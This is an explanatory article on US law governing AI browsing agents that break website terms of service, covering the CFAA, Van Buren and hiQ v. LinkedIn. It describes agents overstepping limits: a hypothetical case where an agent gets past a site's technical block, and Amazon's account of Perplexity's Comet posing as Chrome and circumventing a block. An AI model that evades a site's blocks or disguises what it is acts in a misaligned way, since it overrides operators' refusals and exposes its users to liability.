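# AI browsing agents and the breach of website terms of service

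## Browsing agents and the terms that websites post

A browsing agent is AI software that operates a web browser to carry out a task a person has set, such as comparing prices or buying a product. Many websites forbid automated visitors in their terms of service, the conditions a company posts for using its site. In the United States, breaking those terms may be unlawful access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 federal anti-hacking law, which carries criminal penalties. It may instead be only a breach of contract, and sometimes it is neither. The law does not settle the ethical question of whether an agent should honor terms that its user never personally accepted.

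The user is the person who gives the agent its task. The developer is the company that makes and runs the agent, such as OpenAI, Meta or Perplexity. The site operator is the company whose website the agent visits, such as Amazon or eBay. American law does not treat software as a person that can owe a debt or stand trial, so a court that finds fault with an agent's visit must hold the user, the developer or both responsible.

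Such agents are now consumer products. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026 with a free tier, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI first offered its agents, called Dots, to individuals on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, as Keverenge reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). The company extended them to the lower Plus tier on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists an ongoing apartment search across several websites as one of their tasks. The user in that example names no sites, so the agent chooses them, perhaps while the user is asleep. The user may never see a page whose terms the agent has broken.

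### How an agent shops

A user might ask an agent to buy a replacement filter for a coffee machine for under $30. The developer's software sends the instruction to a language model, along with a list of browser actions that the model can request. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for programmers who build agents on the company's Claude models, describes how a separate program connects the model to the browser. The model outputs an action, such as opening a certain address, and the program carries it out and sends back a description of the page. This description is often text, with a line and a reference tag for each link, box and button. To search for the filter, the model requests a click on the search box's tag, then the words "coffee filter", then the Enter key. The program carries out these actions and returns the contents of the results page, and the model chooses the next click.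 The cycle repeats until the model outputs an ordinary prose message that it has finished.

Some pages contain no usable text, for instance because the site draws its content as an image. The program then sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns the coordinates to click. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a version that works from screenshots alone and can operate a whole desktop.

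A footer link to the terms of service is one line among many, and the model sees the terms only if it opens the link. By default, the page-reading action in Anthropic's guide covers only what is visible on screen, so it may miss the footer of a long page. Even an honest notice asking AI agents to leave has another problem, because it reaches the model in the same way as prompt injection, which is text written to divert an agent from its task. Because of this risk, Anthropic warns programmers to treat everything on a web page as untrusted and trains its models to resist such text.

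The agent often needs the user's account to buy the filter. In the browser that OpenAI runs on its own servers for ChatGPT, the agent pauses at the sign-in page and the user types the password into a form that the model cannot see, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The browser then keeps a cookie, a small file that lets the site recognize a returning visitor, so later visits need no password. Dots can also sign in with a password manager, as Ortiz notes in *Dots opens up* (2026). Muse's model can use logins kept in secure storage without seeing them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). With each method, the site receives a valid sign-in. Unless the agent identifies itself, the site operator has to infer from other signs whether a person or a model is using the account.

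Before the purchase, Stripe, the payments company whose Link service pays for Muse's orders, asks the user to approve the total in the chat. Link then pays with the user's saved payment method or, at shops that do not accept Link, issues a single-use card for that order. The user therefore knows the price before paying, but may not see the shop's checkout page or the small print beside its purchase button.

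### Whose browser, and whose account

An agent's browser can run on the user's machine or on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an extension to the user's own browser that reads and clicks on pages the user has open, including sites where the user has already signed in. Meta instead gives each Muse user a separate virtual computer in its cloud, with its own browser, and the agent keeps working there after the user closes the app. OpenAI offers both kinds, and its *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains when to use each.

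A website receives the network address of the machine that runs the browser. Requests from an agent in the user's browser therefore come from the user's own connection, while requests from a cloud agent come from a data center. This difference doesn't settle whether the user or the developer is the visitor, because in both arrangements the model usually runs on the developer's servers, and the contents of the page are sent there during the task. Who counts as the visitor is central to the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

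An agent can browse logged in or logged out, wherever its browser runs. A logged-out agent sees what any visitor without an account sees, and the site operator has no customer's name to attach to the visit. A logged-in agent can read past orders, change an address and spend money, all in the user's name. OpenAI's cloud browser at first allowed only logged-out browsing. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told customers in July 2026 that a task stopped as soon as a site required a sign-in or a payment. The company added sign-in the following month. Its earlier browser, Atlas, offered an optional logged-out mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* recommended for limiting "the risk of it taking actions as you on websites".

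### What site operators write about automation

Bans on automated visitors are older than browsing agents. eBay's user agreement already prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without the company's permission. Since February 20, 2026, the ban has also named "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (an LLM is a large language model) and any process that tries to place orders without human review, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new wording together, and the comparison suggests that eBay changed less than the headlines implied. The new words appear in parentheses as examples of automated means, so the old ban arguably covered shopping agents too. An agent that waits for its user to approve the order might fall outside the phrase about human review, but it would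 still be banned as a buy-for-me agent.

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) grant customers a license to use the store that excludes "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". A separate section sets conditions for the entry of agents, defined as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone else. An agent must identify itself in every request it sends. It must not imitate the speed of human typing or complete a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to tell people from programs. If anyone asks whether it is a human or a computer, it must answer truthfully. It must also stay away once Amazon has asked it to. The version in force since August 14, 2026 keeps this section, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026).

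Amazon therefore bans only agents that hide what they are and agents it has told to leave. It is unclear how this fits with the license, which also excludes the collection and use of product listings and prices. An agent that identified itself properly and then compared the prices of coffee filters would comply with the section on agents but would still fall outside the license if the license is read literally.

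### Some legal vocabulary

A crime is a wrong that the government prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine or a prison sentence. A breach of contract is a failure to keep a legally enforceable promise. A contract requires assent, an outward sign of agreement, and normally only someone with rights under the contract can sue over a breach, usually for money to cover a loss. A tort, such as trespass, is a civil wrong that does not depend on the wrongdoer having made a promise. Another tort is inducing breach of contract, which means knowingly causing someone to break a contract with a third party. A single visit to a website can involve more than one of these categories. The CFAA is a criminal statute that also allows private companies to sue, and an agent's purchase might put the user in breach of contract while exposing the developer to a tort claim.

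A federal lawsuit starts in a trial court called a district court, which hears the evidence and decides who wins. The loser can appeal to the court of appeals for that region, where usually three judges review the decision for legal error without hearing the witnesses again. A published appeal ruling binds only the trial courts in its own region. The Ninth Circuit is the court of appeals for the western states, including California and Washington, where many technology companies have their headquarters. The Supreme Court is above all of these courts, but it chooses its cases and takes few. Contract claims generally rest on state law even when a federal court hears them.

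Because lawsuits are slow, a company that wants an agent off its site often asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a party while the case is undecided. Before all the evidence is in, the judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would meanwhile suffer harm that money could not repair, how the order would burden each side, and where the public interest lies. On March 9, 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity covering the password-protected parts of Amazon's store, and Perplexity appealed.

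### Four test cases

The facts that matter most to the law are easier to tell apart in simplified cases. The four cases here all involve the user who wants a coffee filter.

In the first case, the agent compares prices. It visits a shop without logging in, reads the public product pages and reports back. A link in the site's footer leads to terms that ban robots, and neither the user nor the agent opens it.

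In case 2, the agent logs in to the user's account at the shop and buys the filter. The account's terms ban agents.

In Case 3, the agent buys the filter through the account, as in Case 2, but the site operator has already sent the developer a cease-and-desist letter, a demand that a named recipient stop.

In Case 4, the site operator puts up a technical block against the agent, but the agent gets past it and buys the filter through the account.

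Real disputes mix these facts. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) gave Amazon's side of its dispute with Perplexity, writing as Amazon's lawyer. By his account, Amazon noticed in August 2025 that Comet's agent was working inside customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block. The formal letter followed on October 31. If this account is right, the facts of Case 4 came before those of Case 3, although Perplexity had already received informal warnings. Kaba was writing as an advocate, so his account calls for some caution, especially on Perplexity's motives.

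An agent can also stop when it meets a block, and one that always did so would never reach Case 4. OpenAI told customers in July 2026 that a cloud browser task might end if a site blocked automated access, and that the agent would then hand the page back to the user.

The cases also differ in whether the user knows that the website objects. A cease-and-desist letter goes to the developer, and the user in Case 3 may never hear of it. Amazon's objection to Muse reached both Meta and the agent's users. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the agent entirely, then blocked the agent from shopping there. From September 20, 2026, Muse users saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorized agent's continued access violated Amazon's conditions, "to which our customers have agreed" (The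 News International, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts*, 2026).

### Three ways of never having accepted

Had those customers agreed? To call terms ones that a user "never personally accepted" can mean at least three different things.

It can mean that nobody accepted the terms, as in Case 1, where they sit behind a link that no one followed. Amazon states at the start of its conditions that anyone who uses its services agrees to them. The law of assent determines whether a company can create a contract this way.

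An agent may be the only one to accept a website's terms. Suppose a shop requires a new account, and the agent fills in the form and clicks "I agree" on the way to the checkout. No human made that click or saw the words beside it. Developers can guard against this by having the agent ask the user first. OpenAI's cloud browser is supposed to ask for confirmation before any step that creates a financial or legal commitment, and a consent box looks like such a step. Even then, the user might approve a one-line summary in a chat window without seeing the terms.

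It can also mean that the user accepted the terms years ago without reading them. Cases 2 to 4 will usually be of this kind, and Amazon relied on such acceptance in its message to Muse users. That acceptance may be weaker than the message implies. A customer who opened an account in 2010 agreed to the 2010 terms, and Amazon treats continued use of its services as agreement to later versions. PPC Land notes that the August 2026 revision came by email and required no click. Amazon also claims that its conditions bind the account holder's household and anyone else who shops under the account. On this view, a teenager who uses an agent to shop through a parent's account has already agreed to Amazon's rules about AI agents, even if neither the teenager nor the parent has read them.

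## When breaking a site's terms counts as unauthorized access: Van Buren

Even if a user accepted a website's terms, breaking them violates the CFAA only if the breach makes the visit unauthorized. For years American courts disagreed about whether it could. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled out most such cases, but a footnote left part of the question open.

### The elements of the offense

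Section 1030(a)(2) is the part of the CFAA that matters most for browsing agents. A person commits this offense by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtaining information. The provision covers any computer connected to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so it covers every website. Reading a page is enough to obtain information. Most of the argument over a website visit is therefore about authorization, which the CFAA does not define.

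The statute defines "exceeds authorized access" as entering a computer with permission and then using that access to obtain or change information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The decision in *Van Buren* depended on the meaning of the word "so".

The access must also be intentional. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Browsing agents make that assumption less reliable. A user who asks for the price of a coffee filter and lets the agent choose the shops may not know which computers it will contact. A prosecutor would struggle to show that this user intended to enter any of them without permission.

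A first offense under this provision is usually a misdemeanor, punishable by up to one year in prison. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to five years, if, for example, the offender acts for commercial advantage or private financial gain. In a typical website case, a company that sues over the same conduct must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, and revenue lost because the company's service goes down. A shop would have trouble showing that much loss from a single visit in which it sold a $30 filter. It might more easily reach $5,000 by counting the hours its engineers spend responding to an agent that thousands of people use.

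### Drew, Nosal and the fear of crime by small print

Because the CFAA doesn't say where authorization comes from, a site operator can argue that its terms of service set the limits of authorization. On that argument, a visitor who breaks any term lacks authorization and commits a federal crime.

Federal prosecutors took this argument to a jury in *United States v. Drew*. Lori Drew, a mother in Missouri, helped create a MySpace profile for a fictional 16-year-old boy to deceive a 13-year-old girl who knew her daughter. The girl killed herself after receiving cruel messages from the account. Prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace kept its servers, charged Drew under the CFAA because the fake profile broke MySpace's terms, which required truthful registration details. The jury convicted Drew of a misdemeanor.

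Judge George Wu overturned the verdict in August 2009. He ruled that convicting someone only for intentionally breaking MySpace's terms would make the statute unconstitutionally vague, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Judge Issues Opinion Overturning Lori Drew's Conviction*. According to Nelson and Milligan (2009), he objected that the prosecution's theory gave the police too much discretion and didn't give internet users enough notice of what the law forbids.

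The theory was hard to repair. Reason's *Federal Judge Repudiates Thomas O'Brien's MySpace Hoax* quotes Wu's reasoning. Users would have to guess which breaches made a visit criminal if only some did, and the statute would become "incredibly overbroad" if they all did. MySpace could also change its terms by posting a notice on its site, so a careful member would have had to reread them at every login.

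Three years later, the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Nosal* (2012) by interpreting the statute, without striking any of it down. David Nosal had left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to download names and contact details from its confidential database. The colleagues had valid logins, but company policy forbade them to disclose the data. The court sat en banc, with more than the usual three judges, and held by nine votes to two that "exceeds authorized access" covers violations of limits on access to information but not of limits on its use.

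Judge Alex Kozinski's opinion gave examples of conduct that the government's view would make criminal, such as playing sudoku at work against company policy or lying about one's looks on a dating site. Until shortly before the opinion, Google's terms had barred minors from using its services, so the government's view would have made many teenagers criminals. The government replied that it would not prosecute trivial breaches, but Kozinski thought nobody should have to rely on a prosecutor's restraint.

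The Congressional Research Service lists the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits as having adopted the broad view, and the Second, Fourth and Ninth as having adopted the narrow one. The same breach could therefore be a crime under this statute in Georgia but not in California.

### The police sergeant and the license plate

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia who could search a state database of license plates from his patrol car. In an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered him about $5,000 to look up a plate, supposedly to check whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login. Department policy allowed such searches only for police work, so he had clearly broken the rules. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

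On appeal, the lawyers argued over whether Van Buren was "entitled so to obtain" the record. The government argued that "so" meant "in that particular manner or circumstance". Van Buren could look up plates for police work but not for cash, and the government therefore said he was not entitled to obtain this record the way he did. His lawyers argued that "so" referred to the only method the sentence had mentioned, using a computer that one has permission to access. Under their reading, an officer whose login opened the record was entitled to obtain it by computer, whatever his reason.

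On June 3, 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Van Buren. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, objected that the government's reading of the word "so" would cover any limit on the circumstances of access, wherever it appeared, including in a private agreement. In her example of two computer folders, someone allowed to open Folder Y but not Folder X does not violate the CFAA by taking information from Folder Y for a forbidden purpose, but may violate it by taking information from Folder X.

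Barrett then compared this reading with the rest of the statute. The phrase "without authorization" covers outside hackers, who have no permission to use the computer at all, while "exceeds authorized access" covers inside hackers, who have permission to use the computer but enter a part of it that is closed to them. Under both clauses, the court asks whether a gate is up or down, meaning whether the person can enter the system or that part of it. As SCOTUSblog explains, the government's reading was inconsistent because it applied purpose-based limits to only one clause. The CFAA's definitions of damage and loss also favored Van Buren because they concern technical harms, such as corrupted files and the cost of restoring them, which an officer does not cause by looking up a license plate for a bad reason.

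The government's reading would also have made criminal liability depend on how a rule was worded. One police department might forbid officers to use a database for private purposes, while another might forbid them to use information from the database for private purposes. The government conceded that only limits on access counted, so breaking the first rule would be a crime and breaking the second would not, even if the officers had done the same thing. The wording of website terms varies at least as much.

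Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. Thomas focused on the word "entitled" and argued that whether a person is entitled to do something depends on the circumstances. In property law, a person who may enter land for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another. Thomas also gave the example of a car rental employee who can look up where the company's cars have been. The employee is entitled to do this to find a stolen car, but nobody would say he is entitled to do it to stalk a former girlfriend.

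A site operator could make the same argument about browsing agents, saying that it opens its accounts to customers who come themselves and that a customer who sends software has no right to enter. Ordinary usage supports Thomas, since few people would say that Van Buren was entitled to sell a search. But the CFAA does not use the language of trespass to land, and Barrett answered that Congress had passed it partly because older property law had failed to deal with computers. The dissent's reading would also have made it a crime to break almost any rule about computer use, which Barrett counted as further support for a result she had already reached from the text.

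### What a gate can be made of

In footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, Barrett declined to decide whether only technology can close a gate or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" can too. The Cato Institute calls the two kinds code-based gates and policy gates, and counts terms of service as policy gates. EFF, the digital rights group, notes that the Court neither adopted nor rejected a rule requiring a technical barrier.

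Van Buren won even though he had broken a policy, perhaps because his department's policy limited only the purpose of a search. A policy that closes off a whole area might be treated differently. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the difference with an employee who plays solitaire at work. If the employer's policy restricts computers to business use, the employee has not violated the CFAA. If the policy bans all access to the "games" folder, footnote 8 leaves room to argue that the employee has violated it, even though the folder has no password.

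Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor, is the best-known defender of a code-based reading. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, takes the decision to mean that the CFAA is a trespass statute and does not make it a crime to break a promise online. Kerr draws support from footnote 9, which cites his brief and connects the gates test with authentication, the process by which a computer checks whether a person's credentials allow entry. On this reading, a password prompt is a gate but a sentence in the terms of service is not. Kerr also considers some restrictions in code to be only "speed bumps" that slow a visitor down, and telling them apart from real barriers takes some understanding of what people regard as private space online.

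A year before *Van Buren*, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., took a similar approach in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited, and they sued the government because they feared prosecution. Judge John Bates held that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. He reasoned that such terms give users poor notice, and that treating them as limits on access would let private companies define federal crimes. The ACLU, which represented the researchers, made a related argument in support of Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). It argued that most automated research tools do only what a person could do by hand, and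 that a broad reading of the CFAA would expose journalists who use them to prosecution.

Code often fails, which is a problem for a code-based reading. If a hacker gets through a badly configured login page, the code has in a sense allowed the access, but nobody wants to call that permission. Kerr can reply that the page was still recognizably a gate, but that reply relies on social understanding as well as code. Under a strict code-based rule, a plain written "keep out" on a folder that someone forgot to lock would also carry no weight.

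In *Consenting to Computer Use* (2016), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, argued that authorization depends on what a computer's owner allows, which the owner can express through code or words. He distinguished the factual question of what the owner has consented to from the legal question of what a court should treat as consent. Under this approach, not every term necessarily counts, but a site operator's words have a role that they would not have under a purely code-based test.

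Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, suggests a narrower approach in which contracts might limit access for insiders such as employees, who agree to conditions when they take a job. Outsiders have agreed to nothing, so they would be liable only for bypassing a technological barrier. An online shopper with an account fits neither category well, because the shopper clicked "I agree" but anyone with an email address could have done the same.

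Judge Wu's old objection applies to all contract-based readings: people do not read terms of service, companies rewrite them at will, and a criminal statute needs clearer limits. Restricting the contract-based reading to terms that close off an area answers only part of this objection, because a company's lawyers could rewrite "no robots" as "robots may not enter any page of this site", and the crime would again depend on a rule's wording.

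Later case law has leaned toward treating access as unauthorized only when someone gets past a technical barrier, but it hasn't settled the question. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), the Third Circuit, whose region includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, rejected CFAA claims against two employees who had broken their employer's computer policies. According to Business Law Today's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, it did so because there was no "code-based hacking". In a passage quoted by Ogletree Deakins, the judges wrote that the gates were up, even if the "road signs" told the women to turn back. The holding covers only current employees and workplace policies. Still, it would be strange if breaking an employer's policy for its staff did not make access unauthorized but breaking terms linked at the bottom of a shop's home page did.

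A cease-and-desist letter is harder to classify because it gives a specific visitor clear notice but does not technically block access. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* treats the effect of both these letters and terms of service as unresolved, although its author expects courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly. Before *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit treated such a letter as important in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*.

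### What federal prosecutors say they will charge

Since May 2022, the Justice Department's *9-48.000*, the CFAA chapter of its manual for prosecutors, has barred federal prosecutors from bringing an "exceeds authorized access" charge based solely on a breach of the terms of a website open to the general public, including sites that anyone can join through free or paid registration. In general, the policy requires that code or configuration, rather than a contract, divide the computer into open and closed areas. It makes a small exception for contracts that ban someone from particular files or accounts in all circumstances, but this exception does not cover the terms of public websites.

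The department also rejects the idea that permission ends automatically when a user breaks a term. Its examples include embellishing a dating profile and using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them. But once someone has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter, the department treats any later access as unauthorized. Even a technical block that fails may help prove that the visitor knew of the objection. Under this policy, a developer in Case 3 or Case 4 is therefore at greater risk than a user in Case 1 or Case 2.

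The charging policy still appears to be in force, since the department's manual included it in May 2026 with no changes marked since 2022. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize the CFAA and other criminal laws against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order does not mention the charging policy or change which access is illegal (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the department's guidance of December 3, 2026 creates no new legal obligations. Under the guidance, unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness, and a company cannot prove that its controls work merely by showing that it told the system to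 follow the law.

The charging policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and the department can rewrite it. It also does not apply to private lawsuits, and the best-known disputes over browsing agents are between companies.

### The coffee filter again

In Case 1, the price comparison, no password or other gate blocks the agent, so the CFAA does not apply on a code-based reading. The Ninth Circuit took much the same view of public pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. Even on a contract-based reading, the site operator would have a weak case, because neither the user nor the agent has opened or agreed to the terms. Federal prosecutors would not bring a charge based on the terms alone.

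Case 2, the purchase through the user's account, is a closer question because the user accepted the ban on agents at sign-up. But the user's own password opens the gate to the account. The user may look at the order history and buy the filter, so these pages are like Folder Y. The terms restrict the manner of the visit, and the Court in *Van Buren* refused to read "so" as covering limits on manner or circumstance. A breach of the ban therefore probably does not make the user's visit unauthorized.

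The site operator could answer that the agent or its developer is a separate visitor, for whom the whole account area is Folder X. Footnote 8 does not rule out this argument. The argument depends on who is accessing the site, and the law firm Ropes & Gray reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it is the user, given how Perplexity's Comet works.

Neither result gives the user or the agent permission to ignore the terms. *Van Buren* settles what one anti-hacking statute forbids, but a shop's rules can bind a customer even when breaking them isn't a crime. Van Buren himself lost his job over the search. IPWatchdog's *Third Circuit Narrows Scope of CFAA and DTSA Claims Against Former Employees* (2025) notes that the Third Circuit in *Durenleau* pointed employers toward claims for breach of contract, fraud and negligence. The Ninth Circuit likewise said that its ruling for Perplexity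 left Amazon free to enforce its terms as a private contract. A company can win under the CFAA and still pay for breaking a site's terms, as hiQ did when its dispute with LinkedIn ended in a $500,000 judgment against it.

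## Public pages and private accounts: hiQ v. LinkedIn and Facebook v. Power Ventures

Much of the American law on visitors whom a site operator has told to stay away comes from two Ninth Circuit cases. hiQ Labs copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read, and the court doubted that the CFAA applied. Power Ventures entered Facebook accounts with the account holders' passwords, and the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. A browsing agent may do both in one task, reading public product pages and then signing in to buy.

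### hiQ's business and LinkedIn's letter

hiQ sold employers information about their own staff. Its bots visited LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and scraped the public profiles, which means that they copied names, job titles, work histories and skills into a database. From this data hiQ produced Keeper, which flagged the employees whom other firms were most likely to recruit, and Skill Mapper, which summarized the skills of a workforce. LinkedIn did not own the data either. Under its user agreement, members own what they post and give LinkedIn a non-exclusive license to use it.

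LinkedIn banned bots that lacked its permission and blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, though it allowed Google's search engine. But LinkedIn employees attended hiQ's conferences from 2015, and one won an award there, according to *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (Berzon, 2022). By 2017, LinkedIn was building Talent Insights, a product that resembled hiQ's Skill Mapper. Two members of the Talent Insights team went to hiQ's conference that April and reported back. A LinkedIn marketing director then sent an email asking about blocking future competitors from scraping, and added that she was all for "knocking out the competition". The Northern District of California quotes her email in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022).

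About a month later, on May 23, 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter. It accused hiQ of breaking the user agreement, threatened action under the CFAA and announced technical measures to keep hiQ out. hiQ sued two weeks later. In August, Judge Edward Chen granted hiQ a preliminary injunction in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. Linkedin Corporation* (Chen, 2017). He ordered LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and stop blocking hiQ from public profiles.

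On appeal, hiQ's key claim was that LinkedIn had wrongfully interfered with its contracts with customers such as eBay and Capital One. LinkedIn raised the CFAA in its defense, arguing that scraping after the letter violated the statute and that hiQ could not use state law to protect access that federal law forbade. The judges therefore had to consider whether a visitor to a public page acts "without authorization" once the site operator has told it to leave. Because hiQ would probably have gone out of business without the injunction, it had to raise only "serious questions" about the law, not show that it was likely to win.

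The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in September 2019. In 2021 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the court to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. On April 18, 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction again.

### Why a public page has no gate

Judge Marsha Berzon, writing for the panel, started from the word "authorization", which implies that people need permission and therefore that the place is normally closed. When the owner of a place open to everyone turns one person away, people ordinarily call that a ban. Berzon compared it to a shopping mall excluding a particular person.

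The statute's history supported the same reading. In 1984 a House committee compared the prohibited conduct to breaking and entering. The original law covered only computers that served the government or held financial or national-security data, none of which were open to the public. When Congress extended the provision in 1996, a Senate committee said the purpose was to protect the privacy and confidentiality of information. Berzon concluded that the ban protects only information that its holder has marked as private by requiring some kind of permission to access it.

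She then sorted computers into those open to the public, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. The gates test from *Van Buren* applies only where a site requires permission. A computer that hosts public pages, in her words, "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place". She added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute narrowly even in a civil case, because its words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases.

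The difficulty with this reasoning is that LinkedIn's defenses worked much like a gate against bots. Later evidence showed that hiQ had been working around them since May 2014. It obtained batches of network addresses from other companies and made its bots imitate human visitors, yet at times in 2017 LinkedIn still stopped 99% or more of its attempts. Berzon's test depends on the site's "generally applicable rules" on access, such as a password requirement for all visitors, so blocking unwelcome bots does not make a public page private. The line is defensible, since anyone with an ordinary browser could still read the profiles. But it means a site operator can work hard to keep a visitor out and still have no protection under the CFAA.

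LinkedIn warned that such a rule would push companies to hide their pages from the public behind passwords. Berzon thought there was a greater danger in letting companies choose who may collect data that they do not own and already show to the public, because this might create "information monopolies".

### How hiQ lost

Despite the injunction, hiQ lost its investors and all its employees, and it wound down its operations in 2018. LinkedIn eventually learned that hiQ was dormant, and Judge Chen dissolved the injunction on August 1, 2022. That November, his ruling on LinkedIn's breach of contract claim became public.

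LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members to scrape, use bots or create a false identity. hiQ had accepted the agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions on LinkedIn, and it had known about the ban on scraping since at least 2015. It therefore did not deny that it had a contract, but argued that the contract was ambiguous because another clause tells members that other people can "see, copy and use" what they share. Judge Chen replied that this clause warns members and does not give scrapers permission. hiQ also argued that the ban on copying was unfair because every browser receives a copy of a page to display it, so merely visiting LinkedIn would be a breach. Judge Chen answered that no reasonable user would read the ban that way.

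The fake accounts came from contractors, whom hiQ called "turkers", who logged in to LinkedIn to confirm by hand the identities of hiQ's customers' employees. When LinkedIn restricted the contractors' real accounts, hiQ told them to open false ones. hiQ said that it was not responsible for what independent contractors did. The Northern District of California held that the contractors were hiQ's legal agents because hiQ had closely controlled how they logged in, so their acts counted as hiQ's own. A developer whose browsing agent signed up for a site under an invented name would find the contractor defense even harder to use, since software cannot be a contractor.

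Judge Chen found that hiQ had breached the agreement both by scraping and through the fake accounts, but he granted judgment only on the fake accounts. The scraping claim needed a trial because LinkedIn might have given up its right to complain. A LinkedIn employee told colleagues in October 2014 that hiQ might be scraping the site, but LinkedIn took no legal step against hiQ until 2017, and its staff attended hiQ's conferences in the meantime. A site operator that tolerates a browsing agent for years and objects later may face the same defense.

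The companies settled in December 2022, before any jury heard the case. LinkedIn and hiQ Labs' *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) sets out the public terms. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated access to LinkedIn without written permission, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". It also had to delete its scraping software and the profile data it held. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) describes the dispute as practically over before the settlement, with hiQ ahead on the CFAA claim but facing a loss on the contract claim.

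### What the case establishes

hiQ's victory is narrower than its reputation. The Ninth Circuit decided that hiQ had raised a serious question, and that reading public data was "likely" not access without authorization. It did not finally decide the point, and its rulings do not bind courts in other regions. Still, Berzon's reasoning is a full interpretation of the statute, and a trial judge in California would need a good reason to depart from it.

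One clause of the settlement seems to contradict that reasoning. In it, hiQ agreed that LinkedIn "may establish liability" under the CFAA for hiQ's data collection practices as well as for the fake accounts. As ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) notes, such a statement sets no precedent because it records an agreement between the parties. hiQ also had little leverage to negotiate better wording, since it was already $895,000 in debt in March 2020. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say* likewise argues that the trend toward open access to public data continues. The firm had represented hiQ, but its reading looks right on this point.

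The case also does not give anyone a right to scrape. For five years, LinkedIn was under a court order to let hiQ reach public profiles, but the order rested on hiQ's state-law claim about its customers' contracts, and Judge Chen ruled for LinkedIn on that claim too in November 2022. A site operator may try to block a bot even where the CFAA does not forbid its visit. Berzon also left open other claims that a scraped company might bring, including breach of contract and copyright infringement.

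LinkedIn wrote its agreement to bind visitors as well as members. Judge Chen did not have to decide whether it binds visitors, because hiQ had signed up and accepted the terms. The contract ruling therefore leaves open whether the terms bind someone who has never signed up and reads one public profile, directly or through a browsing agent.

### Power Ventures and the borrowed password

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In 2008, users gave Power their Facebook usernames and passwords so they could see their Facebook data there. A user who lets a browsing agent into a shopping account makes a similar arrangement.

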